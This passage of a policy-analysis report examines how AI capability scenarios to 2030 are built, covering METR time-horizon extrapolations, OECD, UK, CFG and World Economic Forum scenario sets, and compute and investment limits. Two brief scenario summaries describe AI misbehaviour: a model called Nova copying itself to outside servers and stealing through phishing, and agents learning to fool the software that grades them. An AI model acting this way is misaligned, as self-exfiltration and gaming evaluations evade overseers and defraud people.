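| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 91,000 hours | Over 1 month |

Hobbs and colleagues don't state a start date, but their figures imply October 2025, which is also the cut-off for the information they used. Getting from 137 minutes to 24 days takes eight doublings, or 56 months, and October 2025 is 56 months before June 2030. Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025 would have given about 30 days.

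The OECD paper doesn't define a "day" either. Its extrapolation stops at one month, given as 43,830 minutes, or 30.4 days of 24 hours. METR measures horizons in hours of human work, so one OECD "day" equals three ordinary working days. The 24 days in the Progress Continues scenario are therefore about three and a half months of full-time work. In the scenario's description, AI can do professional tasks that would take a person roughly a month, so a reader who compares that month with the 24 days will underestimate the calculated horizon.

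All these figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, GPT-5's horizon was 26 minutes, and eight doublings would bring it to only 111 hours, or about 14 working days.

### Figures that can't be reproduced

The annex's text misprints GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes. Its table correctly gives 137 minutes, which matches METR's figure at the time of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Starting the calculation from 217 minutes would have produced 39 days rather than 24.

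By coincidence, METR's later estimate for GPT-5 was 214 minutes. The estimate rose because METR used more tasks and new testing software, and METR (2026) says its new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals. Even so, the change would have raised the figure for the Progress Continues scenario from 24 days to "over 1 month".

Hobbs and colleagues also extrapolated six other kinds of task, and several of those results don't follow from the inputs they list. For web navigation, they start from 2.5 minutes with a five-month doubling time, which gives about 4 days in Progress Continues, but they printed 14 days. For simulated robotics, the formula gives 19 hours, but they printed 2 days.

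Both printed figures fit a 65-month count starting in early 2025. With that count, however, the formula gives 2.8 hours for web navigation in Progress Slows, while the paper lists 1 hour. Scientific reasoning is listed as "1 month" in Progress Continues but "over 1 month" in the slower scenario, probably because of a missing symbol. A scenario writer can reuse the OECD's software figures but should recalculate the others.

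### The top curve depends on an arbitrary number

When r is below 1, the expression in brackets in the last formula shrinks to zero after d/(1 − r) months, and the horizon becomes infinite. With a seven-month start and r = 0.9, that happens after 70 months, in August 2031. This date follows from the assumption that doublings keep getting shorter forever, and no evidence about AI points to it.

Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and give dates for some alternatives. The accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the one before, in 2034 if it took 3% less, and in 2037 if there were no acceleration. They don't state what task horizon they count as arrival. About 20 doublings would fit all three dates, which implies a task of 2.4 million hours, or 1,200 working years.

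If each doubling takes 3% less time than the one before, the projected horizon in mid-2030 is 1,200 hours. It rises to 2,300 hours at 5% and 91,000 hours at 10%. At 12.5% or more, it is already infinite by then.

Past data are of limited help in choosing between these values. METR found that a constant doubling time fitted data on models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is evidence against steady acceleration up to early 2025, but growth may have accelerated since. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because it had seen no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

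A writer can make r less arbitrary by tying it to a claim about research. In one version of the last section's feedback loop, each doubling of software efficiency took 7% less time than the one before. If doubling the time horizon takes two doublings of efficiency, each horizon doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. This figure is still a guess, but readers can challenge the reasoning behind it. The example also shows that a weak feedback loop quickly produces absurd numbers if nothing slows it down.

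### The same assumptions from September 2026

Faisal reports newer METR figures that are a better starting point, with a time horizon of one working week that doubles every 3.6 months. The table starts from 40 hours in September 2026 and runs for 45 months to June 2030.

| Assumption | Starting from a 7-month doubling time | Starting from a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau at twice the starting horizon | 80 hours | 80 hours |
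| Each doubling takes 30% longer | 680 hours | 2,500 hours |
| Constant doubling time | 3,400 hours | 230,000 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 35,000 hours | Infinite from September 2029 |

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so these results range from two weeks to more than a century of work, not counting the infinite case.

By 2030, a slowdown from the recent pace gives a result (2,500 hours) close to that of steady progress at the older pace (3,400 hours). Two teams could therefore describe almost the same AI and call one scenario "slowing" and the other "continuing". Teams need to state the starting doubling time as well as whether progress slows, holds steady or speeds up.

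The result also depends on when a slowdown begins. If the calculation starts instead from METR's estimate of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, constant 3.6-month doublings give a horizon of 240,000 hours in June 2030, almost the same as before. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, the horizon is 1,200 hours, half the figure in the table, because the slowdown begins five months earlier.

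Even a well-measured doubling time leaves a wide range of possible horizons. If the 3.6-month doubling time is off by 10% in either direction, roughly the limit of what ErnestScribbler found, the horizon in June 2030 could be anywhere from 105,000 to 610,000 hours. Moving the end date from June to December 2030 triples the horizon at the 3.6-month pace and nearly doubles it at the slower pace, so "2030" is too vague a date for a fast trajectory.

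### Linking time horizons to compute

The curves so far depend only on time, so a writer whose scenario includes a chip shortage can't use them to estimate how much the shortage would slow progress. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker propose a simple rule that halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon. Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so halving it doubles the doubling time.

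They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). They also assume that algorithms improve according to the research formula in the last section, with compute for experiments as the only input. As better methods get harder to find, steady improvement requires ever more experiments. In the long run, the logarithm of efficiency therefore grows in proportion to the logarithm of experimental compute.

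If training and experimental compute grow together, both parts of effective compute depend on one growth rate. The time horizon and compute had each grown at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that is possible only if the horizon follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of effective compute multiplies it by the same factor. The result is:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

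Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The fit levelled off a little for the largest models, possibly because the balance between model size and training text varied within a family. Llama's developers, for example, used the same text for every size of model. Adjusting for this balance raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

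This supports the power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited, since it covers only two model families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. It also doesn't test the more disputable assumption that algorithms would improve more slowly if compute grew more slowly, because it compares models with the same algorithms.

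### A compute slowdown from 2028

Suppose a leading developer's compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2027 and twofold a year after that. On a logarithmic scale, the later growth rate is 43% of the earlier one. On the consensus spending path in the compute section, growth in the world's stock of AI chips would slow by a similar proportion between 2026 and 2030.

The horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months for 15 months, which brings it to about 720 hours. Under the proportional rule, the doubling time then rises to 3.6 ÷ 0.43, or 8.4 months. The horizon doubles about three and a half more times in the remaining 30 months, reaching 8,600 hours by June 2030.

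The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. The table assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year before the slowdown. The third row uses an extension of the model in which experiments and research labour contribute equally, and labour keeps growing at its old rate.

| What happens after 2027 | Doubling time after 2027 | Horizon in June 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth doesn't slow | 3.6 months | 230,000 hours |
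| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 5.4 months | 33,000 hours |
| Compute slows, algorithms depend half on labour | 6.6 months | 17,000 hours |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 8.4 months | 8,600 hours |

In the worst of these cases, the horizon is 27 times shorter than without a slowdown. AI would become able to complete tasks of one working year about seven months later, at the end of 2028, and tasks of 100 working years more than three years later. The delay is greater for longer tasks because more of the doublings needed to reach them fall in the slow period.

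That is also why the delays in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* look so long. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. The slowdown moves the forecast date for AI completing one-month tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. The delay is longer at 80% success because the 80% horizon is further from one month when the slowdown begins.

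### How the rule did in 2026

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. A seven-month doubling time is equivalent to growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's November 2026 estimates of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic, combined with falling hardware costs, imply roughly fourfold to fivefold growth in compute a year. At that rate, the compute rule would predict a doubling time of five to six months, which recent data can test.

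METR's figure is 3.6 months. Faster compute growth can explain only part of the speed-up since 2025. The comparison is rough, because the spending figures include compute for serving users and METR has changed its tasks. However, the model leaves out any effect of extra research labour, human or AI, on algorithmic progress. That effect seems to have mattered, since METR credits AI with most of the current acceleration at Anthropic.

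The proportional rule therefore works best as the pessimistic end of a range. The bottom row of the table could suit a scenario in which people still make the main research decisions. If AI does most of the research and the shortage affects only chips, one of the two middle rows is easier to defend.

### Models with more moving parts

In the compute rule, the writer supplies the path of compute. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, calculates that path from decisions to invest. It has three linked modules:

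- The AI development module turns spending on chips, factories and research into effective compute.
- The automation module turns effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do, and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.
- The macroeconomic module works out how much the economy produces, part of which pays for more AI.

The loop can accelerate growth, because automation creates wealth that funds further automation. Other parts of the model slow growth, including the cost of expanding production quickly, limits on energy and hardware efficiency, and the tasks that AI still can't do. Users can change these assumptions in an online version and choose whether displaced workers all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force.

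*GATE* is useful to a labour ministry because it projects the share of tasks automated, along with wages' main drivers, output and investment, instead of a time horizon in hours. The result probably depends most on how much effective compute full automation requires, which nobody knows. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 1,000-fold error in that requirement shifts the date of full automation by about two and a half years, or by six years if growth falls to 3.2-fold.

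In *GATE*, an imaginary planner chooses the spending that gives people the most consumption over time. In the basic version the planner knows the future, whereas real investors don't know whether the next model will pay for itself. One optional setting adds that uncertainty, which tends to reduce investment, and another makes the planner ignore some of the wider benefits of research. *GATE* also leaves out data shortages and treats the list of work tasks as fixed, so it can't represent either a specialist field held back by missing records or the new jobs that appear as old ones go.

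The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has built a model in which AI speeds up AI research. It uses time horizons to help estimate when AI can take over coding at an AI company. It then estimates how soon AI acquires research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run, and how much faster progress becomes after that. A METR researcher has made a simplified version that estimates the time until near-full automation of AI research (METR, 2026).

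The results of this approach depend heavily on the time horizon AI is assumed to need before it can replace a company's programmers. Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, AI's time horizon reaches 2,000 hours in May 2028 and 200,000 hours in May 2030. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer to the requirement, and a time horizon may not be able to express the requirement at all. Whether the doubling time shortens matters at least as much, as the OECD's top curve showed.

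There is some evidence that the group's earlier curve was too steep for real work. Naam found that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long as those in figures from inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success. These ratios are uncertain for the same reasons as Naam's other comparisons, including the problem of impossible requests.

The models suit different scenarios. The compute rule fits a future where chips limit research, and the AI Futures Project's model fits one where AI researchers drive progress. *GATE* is more useful for studying how investment and automation affect each other. Averaging the three models' results would make little sense because they are built on contradictory assumptions about whether extra AI labour can speed up research without extra compute.

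### What a long horizon says about work

Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month, or about 730 hours, because they think the time horizon is no longer a useful indicator beyond that. From 40 hours in September 2026, AI would pass one month in December 2027 if the time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, or in early 2029 if it doubled every seven months. By the OECD's rule, the time horizon would therefore stop being a useful indicator well before mid-2030 on either trend.

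It is hard to say what a 230,000-hour task would be. It would take one person 116 years of work, so nobody could time a person doing it. A company would divide it among hundreds of people, but METR's measure is meant for work that people can't easily split into independent pieces. Fithian has shown that equal multiples of human time aren't always equal steps in difficulty, even within the range METR has measured, and there are no data for tasks this long.

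The horizon also describes only one kind of work. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude at any one time. For example, the OECD's figures for self-driving start from 93 minutes without human intervention and double every 20 months. At that rate, self-driving would reach 11 hours after 56 months, compared with 585 hours for software.

A department planning its staffing may find it more useful to start from real work. Naam's central estimate of OpenAI's in-house horizon on 1 September 2026 was about 12 minutes at 80% success. By June 2030, that horizon would reach 17 hours, or about two working days, if it doubled every seven months, and 1,200 hours, or about seven months of work, if it doubled every 3.6 months. The 17-hour figure is easier to defend for now because the in-house horizon has grown slowly.

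Even with that figure, the department can't tell how many posts AI could fill. An AI that can finish a two-day report may still depend on a manager to decide that the report is needed, get the finance team to release the data, and answer for the conclusions in front of a committee. The department has to list such duties separately in its staffing plan and judge whether the AI in the scenario can take over each one.

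## Building the capability scale and placing the limits in it

A time horizon in hours is hard to use in a planning workshop. Participants need a few levels of AI capability that are clear enough to plan for, and a reason why AI ended up at each one. Scenario designers must decide where the scale begins and ends, how many levels it has, whether it uses one score or several, and where to place the limits on progress. Published scenario sets differ on all four.

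### How the UK built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its 2023 scenarios using expert workshops and General Morphological Analysis, a method in which a team lists the possible outcomes for several factors and removes combinations that contradict each other. More than 70 experts took part. Desk research and workshops produced 27 sub-uncertainties, which the Office grouped into five critical uncertainties. Each had an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations.

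The team compared every outcome with every other and dropped implausible or incoherent combinations. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting.

Comparing pairs is efficient because one judgement can remove many scenarios. If two outcomes can't coexist, that rules out the 8 of 32 scenarios that contain both. Mistakenly judging a pair incompatible therefore wrongly removes a quarter of the scenarios.

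*The future of AI*, a scenario set from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), used the same method on a larger scale. CFG reduced 25 parameters to nine yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations. It ruled out every future in which the US and China escalate an AI race before AI has automated AI research, because it thought governments would not see AI as a high enough security priority. That judgement alone excluded 128 combinations. Yet the UK's Open Frontier scenario has high tension between the two countries and AI that only assists researchers. The two sets don't strictly conflict, since CFG meant a race between very large state-backed projects. But the difference shows why scenario designers should publish the pairs of answers they rule out, as CFG did.

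CFG also left out a future with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers. A future missing from a scenario set is therefore not necessarily unlikely.

For 2026 the Government Office for Science made labour displacement a sixth axis and scored each axis from 1 to 5. Four of the five scenarios are revisions of earlier ones. The Office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

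| Scenario | Capability | Access | Adoption | Labour displacement | Main limits on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Compute, model designs and specialist data |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Conflict that disrupts chip supply |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | Compute and data for research; compute for users |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Compute and data for research |
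| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Some compute limits on adoption |

### Where the scale begins and ends

On the UK scale, 1 and 5 mark the range of plausible outcomes for 2030 rather than the worst and best AI imaginable. This keeps planners from spending time on futures that nobody expects, but the ends of the scale go out of date. In 2023 the lower end was a system that could only answer prompts under human oversight, and by 2026 AI agents could already do more than that.

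Parts of the June 2026 scale are already out of date too. At level 1, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". That description became outdated in October, when Claude discovered the 3-SAT algorithm.

The date of the slowdown causes a larger problem. In both slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028, and in the matching trajectory AI completes tasks in its best domains that would take an experienced person days. METR's 50% time horizon had already reached about 40 hours by September 2026. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would be close to 180 hours, or a working month, by the start of 2028. That would fit the Office's middle trajectory, in which AI completes tasks that take "a month or longer".

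It would be better to specify that "days" refers to ordinary, untidy work inside an organisation than to start the slowdown earlier or raise the lowest level. AI's horizons are much shorter in such work than on benchmarks, so this keeps level 1 plausible. It also makes the level more useful to an employer.

The top of a scale can also be too low. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) tracks capability with MMMU, a test that combines text and images. Its trajectories start from the five best models' average score of 84.2, so even the "exponential" one can rise by less than 16 points. The Forum's fastest-growing scenario, Supercharged Progress, also has AI capital spending passing $1.3 trillion over 2025–2030. By Vanguard's figures, the largest technology companies' capital spending totals about $1.2 trillion for 2025 and 2026 alone. Not all of that spending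 is for AI, but actual AI investment may still exceed the scenario's.

### How many levels to use

The UK's capability scale has five points, but its scenarios use only three of them, for progress that slows, continues or takes off. Three levels are easy to explain and remember, but the gap between 3 and 5 is wide. At 3, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks, while at 5 it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

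A law firm might want to plan for a level in between, such as AI that drafts and researches better than its partners but still needs them to decide what the client should do. An extra level is worth adding only if planners would act differently there than at the levels on either side.

The World Economic Forum uses two levels of progress, exponential and incremental, and combines each with widespread or limited AI skills in the workforce. This suits a discussion about training staff, but it is less useful for a department that needs to know what AI can do, because "incremental" could describe very different systems.

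CFG's yes-or-no questions are more precise, but small differences can change the answers. CFG counts AI research as automated once AI can make the whole process at least three times faster. Cotra's calculation from METR's findings implies that software progress at Anthropic is already two to three times faster than before. Slightly revising that rough estimate could change CFG's answer from no to yes, even if AI's abilities stayed the same.

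The four OECD cases offer a better way to describe levels. Hobbs and colleagues specify how much help AI needs from people in each:

- Progress Stalls: people write detailed prompts, supply context and review the results.
- Progress Slows: people set clearly defined tasks and check important decisions.
- Progress Continues: people give general directions and set boundaries, and AI often works independently within them.
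- Progress Accelerates: AI pursues broad goals and can revise them when circumstances change.

A manager can compare these descriptions with how a team works now, which is hard to do with a score of 3.

### One score or several

Morphological analysis needs capability to be a single factor. The UK's six axes, each with five points, already allow 15,625 combinations. Replacing the capability score with separate scores for the OECD's nine domains would raise that to about six billion.

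The OECD's variants avoid this problem by changing a few domains within a main case. A writer using the UK method can similarly choose scenarios with one overall score and then add a short profile for the domains that matter to the user. A transport ministry, for example, would need separate scores for vision and robotics but could probably do without one for creativity.

The single score should only label a written description. AI at level 3 isn't three times as capable as AI at level 1, and averaging the scores of several scenarios gives a number that describes none of them.

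### Two slow scenarios with different causes

Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but technical limits and scarce inputs slow progress in Slow Burn, while a conflict that disrupts chip supply slows it in Open Frontier.

In Slow Burn, organisations limit their use of AI because it is unreliable, the law is unclear or the public objects, not because they lack compute. In Open Frontier, the chip shortage restricts use of the most advanced models, so businesses turn to open models that need less compute and can be adapted cheaply. Adoption and labour displacement are each two points higher than in Slow Burn. Security is two points lower, partly because attackers can adapt the same models and remove their safeguards.

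The chip shortage doesn't explain all of this, because the Office also assumes that open models have nearly caught up with closed ones. But a labour ministry that looked only at the capability scores would expect similar futures, even though one has layoffs across the most exposed sectors and the other mostly affects junior staff.

The causes also affect what happens after 2030. In Open Frontier, developers could quickly train larger models with known methods once chips became available again. More chips would help less in Slow Burn, where the Government Office for Science thinks AI may need fundamentally new designs. It warns that institutions could then be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. A new algorithm might come with almost no warning, unlike new chip factories, which would take years to build and be easy to see.

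The Office could have worked out the effects of these causes in more detail. It describes AI's abilities in almost the same words in both scenarios, although a shortage of specialist data should limit AI more in medicine than in software, while a shortage of chips should slow progress much more widely. The Office also needs to explain why developers in Slow Burn have too little compute while users have enough. One possible explanation is the scenario's market correction in 2028, which could leave developers unable to pay for larger training runs even if there were enough chips to run existing models.

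### When compute limits use

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both score 3 for capability and have the same limits on AI research. They differ in how much AI people can use.

In Augmented Growth, adoption outpaces the construction of power grids and data centres, so organisations have to choose where to use AI. Suppose AI could do 60% of a company's office work, but the company can get only a third of the computing power this would take. AI then does 20% of the work, probably the part where it saves the most money. People keep doing the rest, including the 40% that AI could do.

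Augmented Growth has less labour displacement than Transformation Economy partly because compute is scarce, and partly because social expectations and the law keep people involved in most tasks. Scarce compute clearly affects adoption as well as capability in Augmented Growth, and more efficient chips might relieve the shortage for users sooner than for developers.

The Office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to more adoption, but that adoption could stay low even with very capable AI if access is restricted or organisations are slow to change. A department worried about buying systems that nobody uses would have to add its own scenario with high capability and low adoption.

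### Where to put the limits

CFG considered treating several limits as separate factors, including a shortage of high-quality text, constraints on chip supply, a global economic crisis and a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan. It classed all of them as "upstream" drivers, which affect the future mainly through other factors such as automated AI research, and left them out of its nine questions.

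If capability and compute were separate axes, the morphological analysis would produce many combinations that make little sense, such as very rapid progress with hardly any compute. Leaving out the causes altogether would be worse, though, because the two slow UK scenarios would then have the same starting point. CFG describes the causes in the narrative instead. In its Plateau scenario, developers run out of high-quality data, agents learn to fool the software that grades them, and investors lose interest.

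| Set | Levels of capability | How it describes capability | Where limits appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Three, on a five-point scale | One score and a description | In the capability story, with some effects on use |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four, with two variants each | Nine scores | As uncertainties about inputs |
| CFG | Gradual or fast | Yes-or-no questions and a narrative | As upstream causes in the narrative |
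| World Economic Forum | Exponential or incremental | Direction of one benchmark | No separate axis |

For most scenario sets, it is best to keep capability as the axis, state what causes each scenario's level, and record the limits' effects on use under adoption. A limit should have its own axis only if it matters to the user at every level of capability. For example, a ministry responsible for data centres could reasonably treat compute supply as a separate uncertainty, because its plans depend on how many people need to run AI as well as on how good AI is.

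### Falling investment and regulation

Progress can also slow when developers have data, chips and ideas but can't raise money. The Government Office for Science argues that a fall in AI share prices is unlikely to be as severe as the crash of 2008, partly because companies have often paid for their investments out of retained earnings. That argument has become weaker because, by the third quarter of 2026, the largest companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations.

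A fall in investment can also change what developers work on. After the correction in Slow Burn, they concentrate on turning existing models into products. AI could therefore become more useful to businesses while progress at the frontier slows.

Regulation can apply to training, release or use, and each type affects a different part of a scenario. In CFG's Big AI scenario, the US effectively bans the open release of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Closed models keep improving, so the ban mostly affects access. A rule requiring a doctor to approve every AI diagnosis would limit adoption in hospitals but have little effect on what AI could do.

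### Deliberate pacing

Governments or companies might also choose to slow AI down, as in CFG's Diplomacy scenario. In it, an AI model called Nova copies itself to outside servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft. In 2029, after a leading developer warns that it can no longer manage the risks of its newest model, the US and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but both countries let development continue out of public view.

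A scenario like this needs two capability scores, because publicly available AI stops improving while the companies' internal models continue to improve. It also needs an account of how the restriction ends. In one of CFG's endings, countries license developers and review the permitted level of capability every year. In the other, cooperation stalls and AI safety becomes a source of conflict between the great powers.

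The heads of two leading AI companies made proposals in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on AI capability, each of which a company could pass only after showing that it had adequate safeguards.

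These proposals would produce different trajectories. A fixed wait would delay each generation. A limit tied to safeguards could stop progress until developers met the conditions, and nobody knows how long that would take.

The effect of a fixed wait is easier to estimate. Suppose developers need six months for each generation, and from the start of 2028 a wait of two to three months is added to each one. If all work stopped during the wait, the time horizon's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to between 4.8 and 5.4. By June 2030 the horizon would be roughly 34,000 to 55,000 hours, compared with 230,000 without the wait. The real effect would probably be smaller, because developers could keep working with older models. So such a wait wouldn't be enough to put AI at the bottom of the capability scale.

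The UK set has no scenario in which deliberate pacing slows AI. All five scenarios assume that regulation and public opposition haven't prevented the developments they describe. They also leave out UK government action so that departments can use them to test policies. That is sensible for British policies, but a US law or an agreement between American companies to slow AI would be outside a UK department's control, so it belongs in the scenarios, as does a war that disrupts chip supplies.

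### Taking high capability as given

The UK's Department of Health and Social Care kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and reinterpreted access, security, adoption and global cooperation for health and care. For example, it took access to mean whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale and what dependencies that creates. The department then extended each scenario further into the future and tested it in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and others.

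There are good reasons for this choice. The department has little influence over how fast frontier AI improves, but it can decide how the health service buys and governs AI. The three scenarios still differ widely in who controls AI, how safe it is and how many jobs it replaces, and their capability scores range from 3 to 5. If AI progresses more slowly than expected, work on procurement rules and patient safety will still be useful later.

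A shortage of data could hold AI back in medicine even if its general capability is high and it advances quickly in other fields. In both slow UK scenarios, social resistance also discourages some uses of AI in healthcare.

The risk is greatest for decisions that are hard to reverse. If the health service trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans, and the AI turned out to be unreliable, training more radiologists would take years. Buying an AI system on a short contract carries much less risk.

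The department's choice is therefore reasonable for planning how to govern advanced AI, but not for decisions about staff numbers or hospital buildings. For those decisions, it should add at least one scenario in which medical AI falls short of expectations. A lack of usable patient data would be enough to cause this, even without a general slowdown in AI progress.

### Writing a slow scenario

A slow scenario should specify what limits progress, when the limit starts, which domains it affects, what it does to users and what would end it. The table shows an example in which investors lose confidence in AI. The details are illustrative.

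| Entry | In the scenario |
|---|---|
| Binding constraint | Money for new data centres, after AI companies' revenue disappoints investors |
| Start date | Investors pull back in 2027. Builders finish the sites they have paid for, and the chip capacity added each year halves from January 2028 |
| Affected domains | Progress slows in every domain, but least in coding and mathematics, where developers can still make cheap training tasks. Robotics suffers most because companies can't afford large fleets |
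| Effect on use | Existing models remain available and computing is cheap to rent, but developers cut free services to save money |
| What would lift it | Proof that larger models pay for themselves, or a method that gets much more from existing chips. After funding returns, large new data centres take another one to two years |

The slowdown comes after the pullback because construction takes time, so a writer who used the same date for both would make AI slow down too early.

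In this example, if additions to the world's stock of AI chips were halved, the stock would grow about 2.5-fold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030. If a leading developer's compute grew at the same rate, the methods in the last section would give a time horizon of 2,100 to 14,000 hours by June 2030, or one to seven years of human work on benchmark tasks. The range depends on how much algorithmic progress also slowed. With no research take-off and little progress in robotics, this AI would probably score 2 on the UK scale, a level that none of the Office's scenarios uses.

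A conflict that halved the supply of new chips would lead to almost the same total, but most of the table would change. Computing would become expensive, companies would compete for existing chips, and new funding wouldn't help until factories could deliver more. If a slow scenario doesn't include a cause, a department can't use it to judge whether to expect cheap AI or rationed AI, or what to prepare for when the slowdown ends.

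CFG's Plateau scenario has two possible endings to a slowdown. In both, a leading company makes one last attempt with five times more compute than any public model has used. In one ending, the model is only slightly better and investment collapses. In the other, the attempt succeeds and competitors soon catch up. This approach is useful because it lets the scenario set cover both lasting and temporary limits without a separate history for each.

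### Limits that affect each other

When several limits apply at once, the tightest one sets the pace. Suppose a developer can get enough chips to double its compute every year and has enough money to triple it. Its compute will double, because there are no more chips to buy with the extra money. Writers often treat limits as separate brakes, but subtracting something for each one would understate progress. If the chip shortage ended, compute would only triple each year, because money would then be the tightest limit.

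Limits can also share a cause. CFG notes that a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan could trigger a global economic crisis. Chips and money would then run short together, so a scenario in which war stops chip deliveries but investors keep spending as before needs a good explanation.

A chip shortage can even help to remove another limit. In one of the Government Office for Science's 2023 scenarios, global conflict causes a "GPU crunch" in 2025, and only the big companies can afford the remaining chips. Open-source researchers respond by focusing on systems that need less compute, and by the late 2020s they have built highly capable autonomous agents. In Open Frontier, a similar shortage leaves AI at the bottom of the scale. Both outcomes are plausible, but a writer who wants a chip shortage to hold AI back until 2030 should explain why researchers don't find a way around it.

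## Deciding whether to attach probabilities

A minister shown five scenarios will probably ask which one is most likely. The UK Government Office for Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its report, and Hobbs and colleagues assign none to the OECD scenarios because they consider the future too uncertain. Forecasters publish percentages and dates for many of the same outcomes, so a scenario writer has to decide whether to use them.

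### The case against probabilities

The Office distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from past fires. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows even the full range of outcomes, and the Office argues that more data or calculation can't change that. Giving a scenario a percentage would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Planners might also prepare for the scenario with the highest percentage and neglect the others, which would defeat the purpose of having several.

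Hobbs and colleagues give a more modest reason. The experts they consulted expressed "high uncertainty and low confidence" about the pace of progress to 2030, and the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios. That is a reason to keep all four, but some could still be far more likely than others.

Percentages also suit detailed scenarios poorly. Each UK scenario combines outcomes for six critical uncertainties. Even if each outcome had a 50% chance given the others, the combination would have a chance of only 1 in 64. The five scenarios' probabilities also wouldn't add up to 100%, because the Office expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. A probability makes more sense for a capability level, such as AI outperforming experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030.

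The Office does make some judgements of likelihood. In its key findings, it says that AI systems in 2030 will "likely" be more autonomous. Readers may take "likely" to mean anything from 55% to 95%.

### The case for them

Readers given no probabilities tend to supply their own, most easily by counting scenarios. Progress slows in two of the five UK scenarios, continues in two and takes off in one, which suggests odds of 40%, 40% and 20%. But the Office chose its scenarios for contrast, not likelihood. The OECD's four cases similarly suggest 25% each, even for the stall at 2025 levels, which events have already overtaken. Counting can thus make a remote case look as likely as a central one. Users also weight scenarios by leaving some out, as the Department of Health and Social Care did with the two slow UK scenarios.

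Readers can easily take a scenario as a forecast, as happened with *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the scenario, AI research takes off during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues called it their best guess, so readers had some reason to treat it as a prediction. But 2027 was only the most likely year, and the forecasters' median dates were later. They added a note explaining this in November 2025. Two months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, were still correcting substantial errors in news articles.

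The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It covers AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May.

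One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defined as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and expects it in 2047 if it happens.

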